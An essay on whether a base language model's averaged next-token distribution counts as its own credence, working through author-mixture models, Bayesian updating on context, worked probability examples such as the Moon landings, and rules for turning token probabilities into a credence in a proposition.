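# Is a base language model's averaged next-token distribution its own credence?

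## What a base model outputs, and the claim that it is a credence

Given the beginning of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next, and these probabilities add up to 1. Developers make such a model by adjusting a large neural network until it predicts existing writing well. Much of that writing comes from the web, where it is produced by astronomers, novelists, trolls and people who are mistaken. The question is whether the model's probabilities are also its degrees of belief. For example, if it gives some probability to "flat" after the words "The Earth is", does it believe, to that degree, that the Earth is flat?

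### Tokens, pretraining and base models

Researchers call these pieces of text "tokens". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The splits need not follow meaning. For example, the earlier GPT-3 treats "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41".

The next-token distribution is the set of probabilities a model gives to the possible next tokens after a given text. After "Paris is the capital of", a good model puts most of the probability on "France" and leaves a little for continuations such as "fashion". The probability of a longer continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose that after a sentence about Aristotle the model gives "met" 0.02, then "aph" 0.9, then "ysics" 0.99. The probability of "metaphysics" is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.99,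 or about 0.018. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls this product the continuation probability, and distinguishes it from a probability that a model writes in its text, such as "70%" in answer to a question about the chance of rain. The claim examined here is about continuation probabilities.

These numbers come from pretraining, in which the network receives a stretch of text from the corpus and outputs a distribution for the next token. The training procedure then computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually followed, adjusts the network slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 80 of every 100 texts with a certain beginning continue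 with one token and 20 with another, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average penalty of 0.50 (with natural logarithms), while a model that gives 0.99 and 0.01 has an average penalty of 0.93. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) accordingly classes pretraining as distribution estimation, whose ideal product is a copy of the distribution that the text came from.

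A network at this stage is called a base model. If someone types in a question, it may answer or may continue with more questions, since people also write lists of questions. Developers make chat models such as ChatGPT by training the network further, first on examples of instructions with helpful responses, and then to produce responses that score well on a measure of human preference.

That second stage changes what the probabilities are for. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model trained to match faithful reports of the tosses should give "heads" a probability of 0.6, but one trained to guess each toss correctly should give it 1, because always guessing heads succeeds 60% of the time, while guessing heads 60% of the time and tails 40% succeeds only 52% of the time. Rewarding good responses pushes a model towards the second kind of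 distribution, although developers usually add a term that keeps the network close to its pretrained state. A chat model's 0.99 may therefore mean only that training has concentrated probability on one answer. Base models face little of this pressure, although their corpora do contain people's guesses, so their output is the natural place to look for a credence.

### Credence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.7 should think 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. If she doesn't mind gambling, she should buy the ticket at 60 cents and sell it at 80.

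A credence is different from a belief about a chance, though the two are easily confused. Suppose an ordinary coin has come up heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and a trick coin has either two heads or two tails, with no clue as to which. A sensible person has credence 0.5 in heads on the next toss of either coin. But she thinks the ordinary coin's chance of heads is close to 0.5, and the trick coin's is either 0 or 1. If the trick coin then comes up heads, her credence in heads on its next toss rises to 1, while the same result from the ordinary coin hardly changes her credence.

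*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) applies the point to language models. A model can make the same prediction after seeing a long record of outcomes or a single sentence that states the rate, so the prediction alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. The difference shows only in how the prediction responds to new evidence.

### Averaging over authors

When a model has to continue "The Earth is", the author could be a geologist, a flat-Earther, or a novelist whose planet is a disc. The best available prediction averages what each kind of author would write, weighted by the probability that this kind of author is writing. This average is the author mixture. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives the formula for sequences with several hidden modes. It presents the mixture as a property of the ideal prediction and makes no claim about circuits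 inside the network. The weights shift as a text goes on. For example, a reference to a geodesy journal makes the flat-Earther much less likely. The mixture before any context has shifted the weights is the prior predictive distribution. This is somewhat idealised, because even three words give a little evidence about who is writing.

This way of describing language models owes much to *Simulators*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2022 by the pseudonymous writer janus. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics and the characters in its output to things that move under those laws. The laws of physics govern a student sitting an exam, but nobody would say that the laws know the answers. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) took up the idea in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They use "simulator" for the base model together with the loop that draws tokens from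 it, and "simulacrum" for each character that it might be playing. On their account, the simulator maintains a distribution over all the characters who fit the text so far, and the distribution narrows as the text grows.

They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person tells a chat system to think of an object and then tries to guess it. Unlike a human player, the system doesn't choose an object at the start, and each of its answers only has to be consistent with the earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the system may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

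Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the average over authors is not the model's own opinion. In their account, a character can appear to have beliefs, but the simulator has none, and the base model has no "true authentic voice". One can accept their whole description of the output and still deny that the average is anyone's view. They do allow that the spread of the output is informative. A made-up answer will vary widely when regenerated many times, whereas a false answer that comes from wrong information in the model's weights will stay much the same. This pattern does look something like confidence, which is part of the appeal of treating the average as the model's own opinion.

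### The view and the main objection

Two quantities need separate names. The text probability of a proposition is the probability that a model gives to a text asserting it, as against denying it. A world credence is a degree of belief that the proposition is true, whatever anyone writes about it. The view can then go into one sentence:

*A base model's world credence in any proposition is the text probability of that proposition under the model's prior predictive distribution.*

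And the main objection into another:

*The text probability of "the Earth is flat" depends on how many people write that it is flat and on why they write it, so it can stay well above zero however strong the evidence in the same corpus that the Earth is round.*

Wagner and Abend quantify this example with figures from a 2022 survey of American adults. A model that reproduced the population's answers to "Is Earth flat or round?" would reply "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "not sure" 10%. Excluding the "not sure" answers makes the text probability of a flat Earth 10/90, or about 0.11. They object that a model with access to the scientific evidence should not give a flat Earth 10% just because 10% of people believe in it. A corpus is also a worse guide to opinion than a survey, because researchers can correct for who responds to a survey but not for who writes web pages.

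The gap can arise even when writers are honest and accurate. Wagner and Abend also cite Paik and colleagues, who found in 2021 that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. This is reporting bias, the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Every sentence about a green banana may be true, but the text probability of "green" is still a poor guide to what colour bananas usually are.

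A defender of the view can fairly answer part of this objection by pointing out that a credence can be badly wrong and still be a credence. A person who grew up among flat-Earthers might have a credence of 0.11 in a flat Earth, or even 0.9. So the objection has to show that the number is a probability of something else, not just that it is inaccurate. Two people might both give "flat" a probability of 0.11 as the next word, even though one is 89% sure that the Earth is round and the other has no doubt that it is round but expects one text in nine to say otherwise. They would accept the same bets on the next word but very different bets on the shape of the Earth. We can't tell from a next-token distribution alone which of the two a base model resembles, if either.

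Some researchers would rather remove the ambiguity from the training data. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that learns from statements explicitly labelled as either direct observations or claims that somebody made. "Someone claimed x" and "x" are separate statements with separate probabilities. Most ordinary sources enter as claims, along with their author and date, and the predictor has to infer whether x is true. The paper gives requirements for the labelling step but no finished algorithm. The proposal shows that these researchers do not trust imitation of human text to yield honest estimates of what is true, but it does not show that a base model cannot distinguish what is claimed from what is true unaided.

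### Who comes near the view

Nobody appears to have fully defended the view for a base model trained on web text. Many researchers come close to it, often more through what they measure or the terms they use than through argument.

Wagner and Abend oppose reading output probabilities as probabilities of events or as confidence, and they collect examples of researchers who do so. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) defined a model's intrinsic confidence as the probability of generating its answer, and treated a large mismatch between that probability and how confidently the answer was worded as a failure to convey uncertainty. Baan and colleagues (2022) counted a model as calibrated if its probabilities matched the proportions of human annotators who chose each label. This is more like averaging over authors, because it equates the share of people who give an answer with the probability that the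 answer is correct. However, much of the literature that Wagner and Abend criticise concerns instruction-tuned models, and researchers can use a probability as a convenient confidence score without having any theory of what the model believes.

Recent papers still use the vocabulary of belief for token probabilities. A results table in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) labels a probability from a fill-in-the-blank test "belief". *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, to describe what models "believe", then warns that strictly speaking surprisal measures token probability "and nothing more". The paper still comes close to the view that a model's output is a credence when it conjectures that such measures might give more direct access to a model's implicit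 beliefs than its explicit answers do.

The philosophical literature raises an obstacle to this view even before trolls and novelists come in. *Are language models rational?* (2024) observes that a language model's probabilities concern the next token, not strength of belief, so we have to define credence for a language model before asking whether its credences are coherent. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) likewise asks for a principle that would connect probabilities of tokens with credences in propositions. The view needs a bridge principle of this kind.

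Betz and Richardson (2023) make the most explicit commitment to the claim in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*. They equate a model's degree of belief in a statement with the probability it gives to the missing word that would complete the statement. They apply this to models they trained on artificial corpora, produced by 15 simulated authors who write only what they believe. But they concluded that the models of the day trained on ordinary text did not qualify as holders of beliefs at all, because their output was inconsistent and they handled negation badly. So even Betz and Richardson, who come closest to endorsing the claim, do not apply it to the models at issue here. Incoherence is a matter of degree, though, and later models may have reduced it. The objection about who writes what would remain even if a model's probabilities were perfectly coherent.

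Some of the evidence is mathematical and philosophical, and concerns what an average over authors implies and whether any bridge principle leads from that average to a credence about the world. The rest is experimental. Researchers have trained models on corpora whose authors are known, measured real base models against both what people write and what is true, and tried to find an estimate of truth inside a network that differs from its output.

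## How the writing of many authors adds up to one distribution

The author mixture gives the probability of a text as a sum, with one term for each kind of author:

*P(text) = sum over authors of P(author) × P(text given author)*

P(author) is the author weight, the probability that this kind of author is writing. P(text given author) is the probability that such an author would write this text. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) assumes that an author's beliefs and desires lead to an intention to communicate something, and that this intention produces an utterance. The corpus contains the utterances but not the beliefs, desires or intentions, so a model trained on it learns only from the total over all authors. Andreas describes a language model as a smoothed version of that total. He admits that his account of how texts are produced is a simplification, since people sometimes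 write with no particular intention and programs write some of the web.

Consider the proposition that astronauts walked on the Moon in 1969, and suppose for now that every document either asserts it or denies it. Informed authors write 70% of the documents, mistaken authors 15%, trolls 5% and novelists 10%. The landings did happen, so an informed author asserts them with probability 0.98, which leaves a little room for slips and sarcasm. A mistaken author asserts them with probability 0.20, a troll with 0.10 and a novelist with 0.50. The text probability of the landings is then:

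0.70 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.771

These figures are hypothetical, but any others would work the same way. Suppose a forecaster is certain that the Moon landings happened and has to predict what the next document will claim. She should give an assertion a probability of 0.771. If she gave it 1, she would be giving a denial 0, and her penalty for the first document that denied the landings would be infinite under the rule that pretraining uses, because minus the logarithm of 0 is infinite. The 0.229 she gives to a denial is a prediction about authors and doesn't reflect any doubt that the landings happened.

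Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, mark this distinction with separate symbols for the expected frequency of a text in the corpus and the probability that the text is true. In their version of the mixture, the hidden variable is everything a speaker believes about the world, and its weight is the probability that a contributor to the corpus has those beliefs. They point out that a model can produce falsehoods even if every speaker is sincere, because sincere speakers say what they believe, which may be false.

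### How context shifts the author weights

The opening of a document is evidence about who wrote it. By Bayes' rule, the new weight of each kind of author is proportional to the old weight times the probability that this kind of author would write the opening. Suppose a document begins by complaining about what NASA has been hiding for fifty years. An informed author would write such an opening with probability 0.01, a mistaken author with 0.20, a troll with 0.10 and a novelist with 0.02.

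| Kind of author | Weight before the opening | Chance of asserting the landings | Chance of writing the opening | Weight after the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Mistaken | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Troll | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Novelist | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Multiplying each author's old weight by the chance of the opening gives 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007 for the informed author and 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.030 for the mistaken author. The four products add up to 0.044, and dividing each by 0.044 gives the new weights in the last column. With these weights, the text probability of the landings falls from 0.771 to about 0.33.

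The forecaster is as certain of the landings as before. She has learned only that the author is probably a conspiracy theorist. The first figure, 0.771, comes from the prior predictive distribution. The second comes from the posterior predictive distribution, which is the mixture of authors after the context has shifted their weights.

A context can indicate what kind of author is writing without expressing any opinion on the matter at hand. Merrill and colleagues give the example of a text that begins "We swung our swords." The line comes from a poem in the voice of the Viking hero Ragnar Loðbrók, and a character in medieval literature is much more likely to say it than a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. Andreas imagines a text that starts to give the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few people believe this, but to continue the text well, a model has to predict what else such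 a person would believe.

All this describes an ideal predictor, so we need some reason to think that a trained network comes close to one. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) proposes such a reason for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Real documents stay on one subject and in one style, so a model that predicts them well must infer something about the whole document from its first part. Xie and colleagues argue that the same inference lets the model work out what the examples in a prompt have in common.

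In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025), Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues generalize the argument. They consider corpora in which each sequence comes entirely from one of several sources, as when some texts are about Harry Potter and others about Willy Wonka. To reach the lowest possible loss on such a corpus, a predictor must narrow down the source as the sequence goes on. For several artificial sources, they calculated how fast the loss should fall with each additional token. When they trained transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) on these sources, the networks' losses converged to the calculated curves. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on the type of network.

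Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, trained a transformer on sequences of ones and zeros, each generated by its own biased coin, with biases drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They then had the trained network generate many long sequences and recorded the share of ones in each. From an empty prompt, the shares were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, like the biases in training. From a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the shares clustered around 0.18, and their spread closely matched what Bayes' rule gives for that evidence. So this network had learned both the prior and how to update it. But the task had only one hidden number per sequence, drawn from a distribution the researchers had chosen, and nobody knows the true distribution of authors on the web.

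A network could also adapt to its context without averaging. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a language model predicts from only the most probable hypothesis. In the Moon example, such a model would at first predict as if the author were informed and give an assertion of the landings 0.98. After the conspiratorial opening, it would predict as if the author were mistaken and give 0.20, where an averaging model gives 0.33. Pretraining favors averaging, because 77.1% of documents assert the landings, so always predicting 0.98 has a higher average penalty than predicting 0.771. But this doesn't guarantee that a real network averages correctly in every context.

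### What "unconditioned" can mean

This view is about the prior predictive distribution, before anything is known about the author. There are at least three ways to understand this for a real model.

The strictest version is the distribution at the start of a document, when the prompt is empty. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call sampling from this point unconditional generation. The distribution over the first token covers only how documents begin, so by itself it has almost nothing to do with the Moon landings. To get a text probability for the landings, one would have to sample a huge number of documents from the model and count how many assert the landings and how many deny them.

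Such a count depends on which authors mention the subject. The example assumed that every document takes a position on the landings. Suppose instead that most documents never mention them, and that mistaken authors are ten times as likely as other authors to do so. Mistaken authors would still write 15% of all documents, but they would write 64% of those that mention the landings. The text probability of the landings among those documents would be 0.44 instead of 0.771, even though the authors' beliefs and honesty are unchanged.

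Kalai and Vempala also show that falsehoods get probability at the start of a document even if every document in the corpus is true. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. People keep posting new facts of this kind, so a good predictor has to reserve some probability for unseen ones. But it can't distinguish the true unseen claims from the far more numerous false ones, so most of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods. For a model whose probabilities match the language, the rate of false claims should be at least close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If half of the lunch posts report such facts, about half of the lunches that the model generates will be fictitious. This doesn't mean that the model is confident in any of them, since each lunch, real or invented, has only a tiny probability of appearing.

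A more practical option is a bare prompt, such as "The Moon landings were". This makes it easy to compare continuations, but it also shifts the author weights, because people who begin an English text with those four words are an unusual group. "In July 1969, Apollo 11" would select a different group, and "Did the Moon landings really happen?" another. Adding "It is true that" doesn't make a prompt neutral either, because people often write this when conceding a point or when somebody has disputed the claim.

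Developers also use this effect deliberately. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how they can turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant without further training. They put sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question (fourteen, in one case), which makes another helpful reply the most probable continuation. The paper describes this as conditioning in the sense of probability theory. A four-word prompt always conditions the model in the same sense, though usually more weakly.

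Averaging over many contexts cancels out the effect of context and recovers the prior, if each context counts in proportion to its probability. In the Moon example, documents have the conspiratorial opening with probability 0.044, and the text probability is 0.326 after that opening and 0.791 otherwise. The average is 0.044 × 0.326 + 0.956 × 0.791, which is again 0.771. Cleo Nardo's *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* (2023) makes the general point that the expected change in the weights is zero. For real models it is only approximately zero, because they lose the evidence in tokens that drop out of their limited context window.

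However, this average adds nothing to what the start of the document gave. If we average the next-token distribution over every position in every document, we get the overall frequency of each token, with common words like "the" near the top. If we average over prompts that someone chose, such as twenty paraphrases of a question about the Moon, the result depends on which paraphrases they thought of. So the first reading best fits the phrase "before anything is known about the author", but it yields a proportion of documents. The other two readings are easier to apply to a proposition only because someone has selected the authors.

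### Uncertainty about the world

So far the forecaster has been certain of the landings. Suppose now that she isn't, and has a world credence of *c* that they happened. Let *t* be the probability that a text asserts the landings if they happened, and *f* the probability that it asserts them if they didn't. There are two ways to encounter an assertion. With probability *c* the landings happened, and a text asserts them with probability *t*. With probability 1 − *c* they didn't, and a text asserts them with probability *f*. The text probability *q* is therefore:

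*q = ct + (1 − c)f = f + c(t − f)*

In the example, *t* is 0.771. For *f*, suppose that authors' responses would be reversed if the landings were a hoax. Informed authors would know this and assert the landings only 2% of the time, while mistaken authors would assert them 80% of the time, trolls 90% and novelists 50%. This makes *f* 0.229.

If the forecaster gives an assertion a probability of 0.70, her credence is *c* = (0.70 − 0.229) / (0.771 − 0.229), or about 0.87. If she were predicting more reliable authors, with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the same 0.70 would imply a credence of (0.70 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75. So we can't recover *c* from *q* without also knowing how authors respond to the truth. A second context gives us another value of *q*, but also a new *t* and a new *f*.

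The view that *q* always equals *c* requires *t* to be 1 and *f* to be 0, which means texts would have to assert a proposition whenever it is true and never when it is false. In the example, *q* stays between 0.229 and 0.771 whatever the forecaster believes, and it equals *c* only when both are 0.5.

After the conspiratorial opening, the more confident the forecaster is that the landings happened, the lower the probability she gives to a text asserting them. If we suppose that the opening is equally likely whether or not the landings happened, *t* is 0.326 and *f* is 0.674, because most of the likely authors now tend to deny whatever is true.

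The two hidden variables also differ in that the author changes from one document to the next, while whether the landings happened is fixed for the whole corpus. In the experiment by Aswadi and colleagues, by contrast, each sequence had a new coin. If the landings happened, the share of documents asserting them is *t*, and a model with unlimited data could copy this frequency without estimating *c*. We would also see a share of 0.771 if the landings were a hoax that had fooled most people. So a good predictor would need to estimate what is true to predict what people will write mainly for propositions that the corpus rarely discusses.

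Andreas concludes that if a model's corpus comes from people with incompatible beliefs, we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition. That conclusion is stronger than the mathematics supports, because a network could produce the same correct *q* either by copying a frequency or by combining an estimate of *c* with estimates of *t* and *f*.

Some information about meaning survives the averaging. Merrill and colleagues consider idealised speakers who pick at random from the sentences they believe. They prove that one sentence entails another exactly when a speaker who has just said the first is as likely to add the second as to repeat the first. The test gives the same answer whatever share of speakers holds each set of beliefs, provided that no share is zero. So we could learn from an ideal model of these speakers that "John has three cats" entails "John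 has at least two cats". This works because entailment doesn't depend on how many cats John has, and the test doesn't help us find that number. Real speakers don't pick true sentences at random, but Merrill and colleagues prove a similar result for speakers who try to be informative and brief.

### Text probability and pooled opinion

Someone who accepts that *q* isn't the forecaster's own credence might still hope that it is the authors' average credence. Statisticians call a weighted average of people's credences a linear opinion pool. If two experts have credences of 0.9 and 0.5 in rain and we weight them equally, the pool is 0.7.

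The author mixture has the same form as a linear opinion pool, but it averages the probabilities that authors will write something rather than their credences, and people don't usually assert a proposition with a probability equal to their credence in it. Suppose ten historians are each 60% sure that a newly discovered letter is genuine, and each writes "The letter is genuine" because that seems more likely than not. The text probability is 1, while the linear opinion pool gives 0.6. If evidence about the ink then lowers every historian's credence to 0.49, they all write that the letter is a forgery. The text probability drops from 1 to 0, while the pool drops only from 0.6 to 0.49.

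The two would agree if each historian asserted the proposition with probability 0.6, for example by rolling a ten-sided die before writing. They would also nearly agree if the historians wrote down their credences and we counted those instead of the assertions. Hedges such as "probably" preserve some of this information in real text, but people often leave them out.

The authors' average credence, even if recorded perfectly, might not be the right credence to have. Suppose the ten historians all started at 0.5 and each reached 0.6 from a separate, independent clue. Each clue favours authenticity by odds of 3 to 2, so someone who combined all ten would have odds of about 58 to 1, or a credence of 0.98. If all ten historians had read the same clue, the right credence would still be 0.6. Their text would be the same in both cases unless they also described their evidence.

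### Disagreement and ignorance

A text probability of 0.5 can come from disagreement among authors or from the forecaster's ignorance of what they write. Suppose one forecaster knows that exactly half of all authors assert a proposition and half deny it. Another knows that all authors agree but has no idea which side they take. Both should give a probability of 0.5 that the first document they see asserts the proposition, but only the second forecaster should change her prediction for the next author after reading it.

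The equation for *q* can give the same value for different values of *c*. In the Moon example, a forecaster with no idea whether the landings happened would have a *c* of 0.5 and a *q* of 0.5. A forecaster who was certain they happened, but was predicting a corpus in which half the documents denied them, would have a *c* of 1 and also a *q* of 0.5.

Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric if it would remain even if we knew the process that produces the data, and epistemic if it comes from not knowing the process. Fortini (2026) observes in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* that transformers of the kind that Aswadi and colleagues studied output only the total of the two. These transformers don't explicitly represent a distribution over the possible processes, from which we could calculate the epistemic part. Aswadi and colleagues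 similarly point out that the prediction of a category, such as the colour of the next ball from an urn, depends only on the average of the possible rates.

This limits what we can learn from one next-token distribution, but the network itself may contain more information. Riechers and colleagues note that two different histories can lead to the same next-token distribution but require different predictions later on. A network that treated them as equivalent would eventually have a higher loss. For example, the two forecasters above agree about the first document but disagree about the second. A good predictor therefore has to keep track of more than its current output, and researchers have developed methods that try to separate ignorance from disagreement. However, the additional information could still be entirely about authors.

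### Many ways to divide one distribution

We chose four kinds of author for the Moon example, but other mixes would give the same 0.771. We could use a single kind who asserts the landings 77.1% of the time, or two kinds, with 77.1% of authors always asserting the landings and the rest always denying them.

Longer documents can rule out some of these descriptions. Suppose each document makes two statements about the landings, and each author chooses independently each time. Both statements assert the landings in 59% of documents with the single kind of author, 70% with the original four kinds, and 77% with the two kinds who never waver. We could therefore tell from a large enough corpus which of these three descriptions is right.

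But however much text we have, more than one mixture of authors will fit it. Nardo calls this the preferred decomposition problem, and points out that two trivial mixtures always fit perfectly but are uninformative. One has a single author, whose behaviour is the model's entire distribution. The other has a separate author for every possible document, who always writes exactly that document and whose weight is the document's probability.

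Nardo illustrates the problem with a prompt saying that Alice tossed a coin 100 times, followed by the results. Suppose a model gives every sequence of heads and tails the same small probability, except for all heads and all tails, which each get much more. The model can naturally be described as averaging over a fair coin, a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, but the same probabilities also fit one strange coin that usually behaves fairly and sometimes doesn't, or an enormous collection of coins that each produce one fixed sequence.

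Mathematics settles the question in some special cases. De Finetti's theorem covers infinite sequences whose probability doesn't depend on the order of the items, such as draws from an urn when each ball is put back. Any such sequence is a mixture of independent draws at some fixed but unknown rate, and the long-run frequencies in the sequence reveal the rate. Aswadi and colleagues used this to infer a coin's bias from the share of ones in each generated sequence. They also used an extension of the theorem to sequences in which each item depends on the one before. Ordinary text doesn't meet the conditions of either version, because word order matters over long stretches and documents end.

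One response is to choose whichever division is most useful to people. Saying that a model is simulating Julius Caesar and Cicero then just means that a historian of the late Roman Republic would be good at predicting its output. Nardo thinks such claims are true, but that there should also be an objective answer based on the structure of the trained model. He suggests drawing on how physicists have dealt with a similar ambiguity in quantum mechanics, but doesn't work out a solution.

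The text probability doesn't depend on how we divide the authors, but most explanations of it do. If a model gives the landings 0.70, we might say it is 87% sure of them and has allowed for trolls and mistaken people. That explanation assumes particular values of *t* and *f*, and other values would fit the same output. To support one division over the others, we need other evidence, such as a corpus whose authors are known or measurements inside the network. Andreas had both in a small artificial case, and could read the type of author from a trained model's internal state.

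## Rules for turning token probabilities into a probability for a proposition

A next-token distribution assigns probabilities to pieces of text, not to propositions, which are things that can be true or false. The token "Yes" can follow any question, and "Vikings reached North America before Columbus" expresses the same proposition as "Columbus got to North America later than the Vikings". To get a probability for a proposition, someone has to choose a prompt and decide which continuations count for the proposition and which count against it. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) test three bridge principles for doing this and reject them all.

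Suppose a base model receives the text "Is it the case that Vikings reached North America before Columbus?" and gives these invented probabilities to what comes next:

| Continuation | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.32 |
| Other ways of agreeing, such as "Sure" or "They did" | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.08 |
| Other ways of disagreeing, such as "Never" | 0.06 |
| "Probably" | 0.24 |
| Anything else, such as another question | 0.20 |

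### Counting the answers

The simplest rule takes the probability of "Yes", 0.32, as the credence. This is too low because it leaves out answers such as "Sure", which express the same agreement. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) call this problem "surface form competition", because different wordings of one answer compete for a fixed amount of probability. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a model puts much of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option, and may leave less for "whirlpool bath" than for "puddle". Similarly, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one.

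Holtzman and colleagues propose dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:". This keeps answers from being ranked low merely because their wording is rare. It raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on one set of commonsense questions from 61.0% to 66.7%. But the resulting ratio can be far above 1, so it ranks the answers without giving a credence in any of them.

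Ranking answers is also easier than assigning them probabilities. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competing wordings can't change a model's choice if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if "Yes" had 0.90 and "No" had 0.04, the remaining 0.06 couldn't put "No" ahead. But a credence has to be a particular number, and the total probability of agreement could still be anything from 0.90 to 0.96.

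Keeling and Street's second rule adds up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, which gives 0.42. This solves the problem of synonyms, but the total still depends on how often the model answers at all. If another model were more likely to follow the question with another question, the rule would assign it a lower credence about the Vikings, even if it divided its answers between "Yes" and "No" in the same proportions.

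Dividing by the total probability of agreeing or disagreeing removes this dependence. Keeling and Street call this the normalised bridge principle. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (revised November 2025) adopt the same ratio as their definition of credence and call it the Minimal Assent Connection. They write *as(p)* for the total probability of all replies that assent to *p* after the prompt "Is it the case that *p*?", and *ds(p)* for the total probability of all replies that dissent. The credence is then:

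*cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))*

For the Vikings this is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.14), or 0.75. Since nobody can list every way of agreeing, Hofweber and colleagues suggest that counting only "Yes" and "No" may be good enough in practice. That gives 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.08), or 0.80. They leave it to experiments to show how close this approximation is for a given model.

The probability of "Yes" already includes every longer reply that begins with it, so adding the probability of "Yes, they did" to the sum would count that reply twice. The first token can also be misleading, because "No" might be the start of "No doubt about it", which means yes.

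Hofweber and colleagues say that their formula measures revealed belief, which is the belief a model shows in its answers, and that it would fail for a model that can lie. They also doubt that base models have beliefs, so on their view the formula gives a base model's credences only if it has any.

### Where "probably" belongs

The ratio ignores the 0.24 probability of "Probably". Keeling and Street object that this is inconsistent. "Yes" and "No" are counted, and "triangle" and "Basingstoke" ignored, because "Yes" and "No" express an attitude to the proposition, but "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely" express attitudes too. Counting these words as well would mean combining two scales, since "probably" expresses a degree of confidence and also has a probability of appearing. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to turn a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into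 a single credence.

Hofweber and colleagues have a different reason for leaving out hedged answers. People should say they are certain only if their credence is high. To check whether a model meets this standard, one needs a credence that doesn't already depend on the model's hedges. They treat "I am quite sure that *p*" as an assertion of *p* plus a comment on the speaker's state of mind, and they count only the assertion as assent.

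This is a reasonable answer to the charge of inconsistency, because it excludes hedges to keep the check possible, without implying that they are irrelevant. But it can make the credence depend on a small and unusual part of the distribution. If a model assigns 0.90 to "Probably", 0.099 to "Yes" and 0.001 to "No", the formula gives a credence of 0.99, although the model would hedge nine times out of ten.

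One could instead give each hedge a number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 models what such words mean as percentages and got answers close to those people gave in earlier research. If "probably" means 0.7, the credence about the Vikings is (0.42 + 0.24 × 0.7) / 0.80, or about 0.74. Counting "Probably" as full agreement would give 0.66 / 0.80, or about 0.83.

A rule can include hedges, but it then measures the average opinion that the replies express. If "Probably" counts as 0.7, a model that always replies "Probably" would score 0.7, and so would one that replies "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" 30% of the time. The first pattern looks like one uncertain opinion, while the second could come from a population in which nobody has any doubt. The score is again a linear opinion pool, taken over whoever would answer this particular question.

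### Rewording the question

Keeling and Street's other objection is that equivalent questions give different probabilities. For example, models assign different probabilities to "Yes" after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and after "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" If a rule relies on one wording, the choice of that wording is arbitrary. Hofweber and colleagues fix the form of the question as "Is it the case that *p*?" but don't explain why this form is better than others. Fixing the form also doesn't fully solve the problem, because *p* itself can be worded in many ways.

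*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) states that anyone whose beliefs are about the world must have the same confidence in a proposition under any two equivalent wordings. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) observes that if the numbers belong to the wordings rather than to what they describe, the axioms of probability have nothing to constrain.

A base model's numbers should differ when the wording changes the author weights, as it did with the prompts about the Moon landings, because a good predictor of text should respond to that change. This sensitivity can therefore improve next-token predictions, even though it counts against treating the number as a credence.

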